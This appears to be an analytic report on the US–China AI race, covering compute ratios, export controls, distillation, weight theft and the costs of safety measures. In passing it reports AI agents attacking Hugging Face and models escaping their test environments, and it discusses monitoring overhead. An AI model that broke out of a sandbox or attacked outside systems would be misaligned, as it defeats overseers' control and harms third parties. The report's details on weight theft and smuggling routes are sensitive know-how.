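A compute ratio can be converted into the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the leader has R times as much compute and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year, that time is t years, where g^t = R, so t = ln R / ln g.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that pace still holds, a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of 17 to 20 months. The table shows the lead in months for other ratios and growth rates.

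| Compute ratio | Compute doubles yearly | Triples | Grows fourfold | Grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 7 | 34 | 21 | 17 | 15 |
| 3.5 | 22 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Parrack calls the 9 to 1 advantage a "multiyear lead". That is a lead of two years if compute triples every year, but only 16 to 19 months at the historical growth rate of the largest training runs. A country's total stock of chips may well grow more slowly than its largest training run. If so, Parrack's description is fair.

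Better algorithms shorten the delay for Chinese developers. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. If Chinese developers learn the new methods as soon as American ones do, they gain from both trends, and a tenfold disadvantage in compute delays them by only 10 or 11 months. The estimate dates from early 2024, before AI did much of the research, so algorithms may now be improving faster. American companies could lengthen the delay by keeping their methods secret, but AI Futures Project thinks such secrets leak too easily for a large gap to last. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and outsiders can learn a lot about a model by using it.

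### How compute becomes research speed

Compute also lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and, increasingly, use more AIs as researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than the compute advantage because research is hard to divide up. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers working in parallel often try the same idea.

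These two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, since 3.5 to the power 0.5 is 1.87. The exponent is an informed guess. With an exponent of 0.3, the same advantage would make research only 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7, 2.4 times as fast. Settling the question would require giving similar laboratories very different amounts of compute for a year, which nobody has done.

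A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain nearly eleven months on it every year if nothing leaked, yet in November 2026 Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months. Either the advantage in speed is smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers get much of their progress from American ones, through distillation and other means.

China could also try to compensate with more research talent. AI Futures Project says that even if China got two to four times as much, it would hardly matter. In its model, a thousandfold increase in talent, with every researcher as good as the best people today, speeds up progress only 25-fold if compute stays fixed. But if the same relationship held for small changes, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is as much as Parrack expects from the American advantage in compute. AI Futures Project's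 better reason for discounting talent is that once AI systems do most of the research, the number of researchers a country has will depend on how many chips it can run them on.

The same is true of AI workers outside research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half of its compute into research and a single American laboratory matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American laboratories each match China's research compute, the ratio is still 15 to 1.

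### If China pooled its compute

A national total overstates the American advantage at the frontier, because no American developer has more than a fraction of it. AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In its scenario, China owns 15% of the world's chips and moves two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. American compute stays divided among companies, and the leading one has 15% to 20% of the world total. That company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, compared with a national advantage of 5 to 1.

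If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, having 1.5 to 2 times as much as China amounts to a lead of 3 to 6 months, which is how far AI Futures Project expected China to trail through 2028. The newer estimates imply a larger American lead. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and China pools the same two-thirds of its chips, the leading American company would have about 2.7 to 3.6 times as much compute as the Chinese project, a lead of roughly 7 to 11 months.

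CSIS goes further and argues that, whatever the national totals, China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. CSIS adds that China could hide such a cluster inside an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a large dam, where its electricity use would attract no attention, and that the United States might learn of a major advance only a year or two later.

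Pooling becomes harder as training runs grow. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, equal to most of China's stock in 2025. That stock mixes Huawei chips, weakened Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and smuggled chips, and making them work together on one model would be a serious engineering problem. China's existing attempt to pool compute, a national network launched in 2022, aimed for only 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Five American AI companies already had about 30 times as much that year.

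A pooled project would leave China with little compute for anything else. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. They use the rest to test ideas and serve customers, whose payments fund the next generation of models. If China put most of its chips into one model, it could match the best American models but then lack the chips to run its own widely. Pooling would also mean taking chips from Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies that want them for their own models, and as of late 2026 those companies still train separately. If China pooled its chips anyway, the US government could respond by combining the chips of several American companies, which would restore much of the original American advantage.

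### Export controls and the ways round them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has also worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on selling chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December. China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith, who suspects that Beijing was partly responsible. Some Chinese officials may want to make their companies use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or getting better chips by other routes.

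Chinese companies had several possible routes to restricted chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on AI chips without formally replacing it. This apparently allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore to buy Blackwells, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server company, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. AI Futures Project puts the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, at $200 million, less than a twelfth of that sum.

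Chinese companies could also rent the chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China's weakness in chipmaking has made it dependent on foreign cloud compute, among other effects. After leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, BIS (2026) released a rule on 15 November to restrict the practice. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Commerce Department then added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, and Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, resigned from Nvidia at its board's request.

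*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, less than 1% of a training cluster of 100,000. Sites networked to work as one count together, so a Chinese developer could not train a large model on many small linked sites without crossing the threshold. It might still rent small amounts of compute at separate sites, which would be more useful for running models than for training them.

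The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. How much compute China loses will depend on how many licences the government grants and on whether it catches those who never apply.

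### What large sales would do

Older chips can still be useful. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports tight controls, estimates that Chinese laboratories with access to H200s could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for about 50% more money, some of which the Chinese government would probably pay. The institute's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) examines a more generous proposal, to sell China a Blackwell chip with half the performance of a B300 at half the price. A buyer could match the B300's performance for the same money by ordering twice as many. The administration has said that Blackwells should not go to China.

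Rhodium Group has projected how different policies would change the ratio. In its first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces strict limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results also depend on how quickly China increases its chip production. The last column converts the 2030 ratio into time, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

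| American policy | Growth in Chinese chip output | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | Worth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | Weak | 7 | 5 | 14 months |
| Deals with Beijing | Strong | 7 | 3 | 10 months |
| Strict controls | Weak | 12 | 17 | 25 months |
| Strict controls | Strong | 12 | 5 | 14 months |

The projections help to judge Huang's argument that controls speed up China's own chip industry. If he is completely right, strict controls cause strong growth in Chinese output and deals keep it weak, so the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. If American policy makes no difference to Chinese output, deals reduce the ratio from 17 to 5 when Chinese growth is weak, or from 5 to 3 when it is strong. On these figures, deals at best leave the United States no worse off in 2030, and they give up a much larger advantage in 2027.

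Renting does have one advantage over selling, because an American cloud provider can cut off a customer in a crisis. This would give Washington some leverage in the first scenario, unless China had built enough compute of its own by then.

Selling American chips to China probably would not slow its chipmakers much. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American export controls to push it, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls. The Institute for Progress also expects H200 sales to add to China's total compute without doing much to slow its efforts to replace American chips.

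### When China could make its own chips

China's main chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines. It makes its most advanced chips on an older generation of machines by printing each complex pattern in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC reached 7 nanometres, an industry label for a generation of chips, this way in 2022, sooner than experts had thought possible. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the Council considers very aggressive assumptions, the total computing power of its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

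Huawei has reportedly tested a prototype EUV machine. According to CSIS, it aims to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027, but in June 2026 Feith still saw Huawei falling further behind Nvidia. CSIS also warns against assuming that China must copy ASML. China could develop a different light source, new materials or algorithms that need much less compute, just as it became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines.

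AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces the controls and extends them to chipmaking equipment and components. Equipment may matter more than finished chips in the long run, because each machine makes chips for years. Feith considers the equipment controls loose. Chinese factories still buy large amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that ship it from abroad.

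Because of these dates, it matters when AGI arrives. If it comes in 2028, China will still depend on chips that it buys, rents or smuggles, and in all of Rhodium Group's projections the United States has at least seven times as much compute as China in 2027. If AGI comes in the mid-2030s, China may have its own chip industry, and its advantage in electricity will matter more once it has enough chips to use the power. AI Futures Project thinks China would be in a strong position then.

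A delay of about a year would reduce the American advantage much less. In Rhodium Group's worst case for the United States, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 7 in 2027 to 3 in 2030, and the equivalent lead in time falls from 17 months to 10. Each year of waiting would shorten the lead by about two and a half months. If controls are strict and Chinese output grows slowly, waiting would lengthen it.

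Training compute may also grow more slowly by the 2030s, since companies cannot multiply their spending indefinitely. Any remaining advantage would then last longer. If compute only doubled each year, a 3 to 1 advantage would equal a lead of 19 months, slightly more than a 7 to 1 advantage gives when compute grows fourfold each year.

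## How far Chinese models trail, and how much they depend on American ones

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were about three months behind the best public American models on general tests, and roughly four to seven months behind in hacking. Including unreleased American models would probably widen the gap. Some of China's progress comes from American models, chips and research, so the gap could change if China lost that help or American companies slowed down.

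### The main measurements

Most analysts measure the gap by taking the score of the follower's best model and finding the first date on which one of the leader's models scored as high. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes similar comparisons for general ability, hacking and visual reasoning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, gives the gap as a percentage, which the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reports in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

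| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
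| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning | 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October | Chinese and American models | 3% |

Raschka's three-month lag is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day after that because nobody had published a better open-weight model.

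The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

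Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and acts against distillation. This is the highest recent figure for the gap, but it is not a measurement.

### Why some gaps close while others widen

A small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in time. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a lag of 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored about 12% below the leader, a lag of 177 days.

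A one-month lead also represented more progress late in the year. The best closed models passed Ergo's score of 323 in June and Kimi's score of 337 at the start of September, and had reached 368 by early December. They seem to have improved about twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer.

The percentage gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of test. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% by October. But Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in March, according to China Daily. The gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. If one model gets 97% of the questions right and another gets 95%, they look almost equal, although the first makes 40% fewer mistakes.

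On a hard test, a sudden improvement in the leading models can make a short lag look large. In April 2026, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. A Chinese model that had not yet made the same jump would score far lower even if it were only a few months behind. This probably explains much of Kimi K3's low score in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at breaking into three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. AISI concluded that the gap in months had stayed about the same.

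The lag of open-weight models shrinks if the trend starts with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but may grow if it starts with DeepSeek R1 a month later. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the lag peaked near ten months with V3 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

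That analysis also found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Public questions can get into a model's training data by accident, and developers can choose training data that resembles them. American developers can do this too, so the difference suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models more than those of closed ones.

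Chinese developers have improved fastest in coding. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between Chinese and American models fell in June after GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Dborin found in *Prediction* that the trend in one popular index pointed to the gap closing by 3 December 2026. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months, and much of the improvement was in coding. On 3 December, Raschka found a three-month lag on a related index.

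In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up about eleven months after September 2026. Because the earlier trend did not hold, this similar extrapolation is a weak basis for policy.

Most of these comparisons are also between open-weight and closed models, rather than between Chinese and American ones. Ergo is an American open-weight model, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

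The American lead is longer if unreleased models are counted. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, compares Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, and finds a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and counting it would raise the gap to about six months. This larger gap matters more for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. The gap between released models can also mislead people judging the effects of pacing. If American companies spent longer testing finished models before releasing them, the public gap would shrink even if their internal lead stayed the same.

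### Homegrown and American-derived progress

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese progress into two groups. The homegrown sources are China's own compute, talent and data. The American-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return to China with what they have learned, and the use of American models as assistants.

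There is good evidence that some of China's ability is homegrown. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) cites LongCat as an example of how widely AI skills are spread in China. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so the failure of one or two would not remove China from the race. But popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, and Meituan could have distilled American models even though it used no American chips.

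Chinese companies also use their compute efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Better engineering must explain part of how such companies stay within months of the frontier, but they are also fast followers that learn from American results.

Tang Jie of Z.ai told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches. A country that is good at improving other people's methods can follow closely for years, but that record is weak evidence of how fast it would progress with nobody to follow.

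### How distillation works and what it contributes

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher's answers can include worked solutions, code and the steps an agent takes to finish a job. By using these answers, the developer avoids paying experts to write examples.

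AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small academic case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

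Companies work on a much larger scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, collects Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts and cover different periods.

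Distillation is hard to stop because distillers are hard to tell apart from ordinary customers. The operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Many users also reach American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Blocking a transfer station can cut off ordinary customers as well as distillers.

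Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that analysts see other explanations.

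*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, gives a technical reason for doubt. Developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The large gains come during reinforcement learning. Chinese developers could also hire experts at home to write the starting data, but they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier.

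But a small part of training can be important. A model that never solves a problem gets no correct attempts to learn from, so good starting data can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. Hiring experts would also take time, which would add to the American lead.

Anthropic's counts give some support to the sceptics. If copying Claude were the main source of progress, the companies that copied it most should have the best models. But Moonshot made the best open-weight model of December with about an eighth as many reported exchanges with Claude as Alibaba. DeepSeek, with far fewer than Moonshot, made the model that reduced the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence to 3%. This is weak evidence because the companies may have distilled other American models or used accounts that Anthropic never found.

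### What the 2026 crackdown did

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. In July 2026 US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. In September US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their technical defences.

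The first signs of an effect came in November, when Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected the new American limits on renting chips abroad to push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

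A longer interval between releases would widen the measured gap considerably. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind whenever it releases a model, and no other Chinese developer does better in the meantime. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to eight months just before each release and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Ahmed's nine months is therefore plausible as a forecast. But other Chinese companies release models in between, which keeps the national gap smaller than any one company's.

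This evidence comes from a few unnamed people. Z.ai has also kept improving despite the crackdown. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs as well as models three or four times as large. The chip rule also took effect just as the distillation safeguards were starting to work, so no one will be able to tell from a delay in 2027 which of them caused it.

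### Theft of weights and research secrets

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the theft takes 23 days and the company has a much better chance of noticing it. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

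The standard study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking the hardware supply chain, and defined five levels of security:

- **Level 1** stops amateurs.
- **Level 2** stops professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3** stops criminal gangs and most insiders.
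- **Level 4** stops routine operations by leading state hackers.
- **Level 5** stops the most capable states when the theft is a top priority.

Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since worked on standards for that level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate that AI companies are at about level 2 or 3 on this scale. If they are right, a determined Chinese operation would probably succeed.

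AI is also making attacks cheaper. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use stronger American models to find the same flaws first, but they have to install the fixes on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed.

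Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because a person can remember them, and a description of a better training method may fit on a page. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, though not its models.

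A thief who stole the weights of the best American model would catch up immediately, but only until the Americans built a better one, and would need enough chips to run the stolen model. A stolen method would help for longer, because it would improve every later model the thief trained. Tilmanr and Schaeffer include espionage in their list but don't estimate its size, and a successful theft might never become public. Claims that espionage explains little or much of China's progress are therefore mostly guesses.

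### What the gap would become if American companies slowed down

Tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote their December post for people who want American companies to pace themselves even without a deal with China. They argue that it is less useful to ask how many months Chinese models trail by than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down.

If the United States slowed down, China's homegrown progress would continue at its old speed. Progress derived from American work would slow down too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to distil and fewer new methods to learn. A country that relied on homegrown progress would catch up and could then move ahead. If China relied entirely on American work, it could come close to the American level but would struggle to pass it. Two countries that are both three months behind could therefore pose very different risks to a leader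 that slows down.

By the same reasoning, security is part of pacing. If the United States slowed down and also stopped most distillation, smuggling and theft, China would lose much of what helps it catch up. Tilmanr and Schaeffer would start with distillation, because it may have a large influence on Chinese models and is comparatively easy to fix. If the Zyphra developer is right that Chinese companies could replace distilled data with work by domestic experts, stopping distillation would help only temporarily.

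If American companies kept training new models but released them later, outsiders could not distil them in the meantime, though spies could still steal them. Training new models more slowly would leave less to distil or steal, but it would also shrink the American lead over what Chinese developers could build on their own.

Several kinds of evidence would help to answer the question:

- **Chinese progress after the crackdown.** If the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot arrive on time and do well on private tests, despite much less access to Claude and GPT models, most of their progress is probably homegrown. A long delay would be harder to interpret because of the chip rule.
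- **Controlled training experiments.** A laboratory could train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one with American outputs and one with data from human experts. The difference in ability and cost would show what distillation adds. Researchers could do this now with small models, although the results might not hold for large ones.
- **Original Chinese advances.** If Chinese developers often reached new abilities before any American model had shown them, they could clearly progress without a leader to copy. ByteDance's Seedance, which Gul considers one of the most capable video generators, suggests that this has begun in video. The more important test is whether it happens in coding and AI research.
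- **Pauses at the American frontier.** When the best American models stop improving for a few months, Chinese progress should slow soon afterwards if it is mostly American-derived. So far such pauses have been short, and companies have continued to improve their internal models during them.

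## What safety costs in money and time

How much time the United States would lose to safety depends on which measures it takes. Testing models and publishing the results costs developers money but takes very little time. Safety research uses staff and compute that could have gone into making models more capable. Only deliberate delay is likely to use up a lead of several months.

### Testing and disclosure

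In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the best-known American safety rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball. These rules mostly required the biggest developers to publish their safety policies and the standards they set for their models' behaviour, and not to punish whistleblowers. Developers would also have to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could.

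Alexander started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth of that. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% for everything. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which campaigners would probably ask for next.

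If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less training. A country that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could now train one about 9.8 times as big. If the compute for frontier training grows fourfold a year, that loss sets a developer back about five days.

The price of a training run is the weakest number here. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You found that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. A single run at the top of Alexander's range would cost nearly twice that. If a run costs only $2.5 billion, $25 million of testing is 1% of it, and the other costs could bring the total to 10%. But the $25 million is a yearly budget, so it is fairer to compare it with a company's yearly spending on compute.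 It is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's, so Alexander's conclusion still holds.

If Alexander's estimate were too low by a factor of ten, a rule would add 10% to training costs and set a developer back by about 25 days. He accepts that ten such rules could decide a close race, but he thinks chip exports matter far more. He cites a projection that selling Blackwell chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from at least 10:1 to about 2:1.

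Some safety rules could even help the United States against China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to know whether such rules would shrink or extend the American lead.

His estimate covers the cost of tests, paperwork and audits for a developer that otherwise builds as fast as it can. It leaves out the time lost to deliberate delays, such as waiting six months before the next training run, which may add no expense. His essay considers pauses only under a treaty that China would also sign, so he had no need to work out what the United States would lose by slowing down alone.

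### Safety research and monitoring

One of the few published figures for safety research comes from Anthropic. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research driven by AI itself took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

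These percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. If we assume that half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development, safety work would get about $1.2 billion of compute a year, nearly fifty times Alexander's testing budget.

Even a large increase in safety research might slow AI progress only slightly. If Anthropic tripled the share to 18% and took all the extra compute from capability research, capability research would have about 13% less compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, it would slow by about 7%, losing less than a month of progress a year. This assumes the company could find enough good safety researchers and useful experiments, which may be harder than finding the chips.

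Monitoring is more expensive. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began monitoring many more of its training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models rather than train them) under monitoring. If OpenAI needed 20% more compute for everything, the loss would equal about seven weeks of growth at the fourfold rate. The real loss is smaller because the overhead applies to only part of its work. A constant overhead also delays a developer only once, while the delay from slower research grows every month.

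Less information is available about staff. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its models got out of their test environments. Moving product engineers probably slows products more than research. Some of them may be working on reliability in the ordinary sense of keeping a service running.

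A company can also take compute for safety from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays new models, but gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new models unchanged, so the developer loses no ground to a rival. The better choice depends on how much customers would gain once the most advanced models were finished. If they would gain a great deal, the developer should avoid delay and take the compute from customers.

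In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

If this is roughly right, a country could make AI much safer without giving up any of its lead. But the starting probabilities and the amount researchers learn from each unit of compute are assumptions. The model also has the developer's compute already committed, but companies buy chips partly with revenue from customers, so serving fewer customers this year could mean fewer chips next year. And a 14% chance of catastrophe is far too high for a strong safety guarantee, so a developer might still have to slow down.

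### What the companies do not disclose

Anthropic's 6% covers one company in one week. That week ended on the day OpenAI discovered its agents attacking Hugging Face, so the figure predates any changes Anthropic made in response. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. A percentage also doesn't show how much compute or how many people it represents. OpenAI's 20% measures the overhead of one safeguard, so the two figures don't show how much one company devotes to safety compared with the other.

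Safety research is also hard to define. Research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. By that definition, Anthropic's share could be well below 6%.

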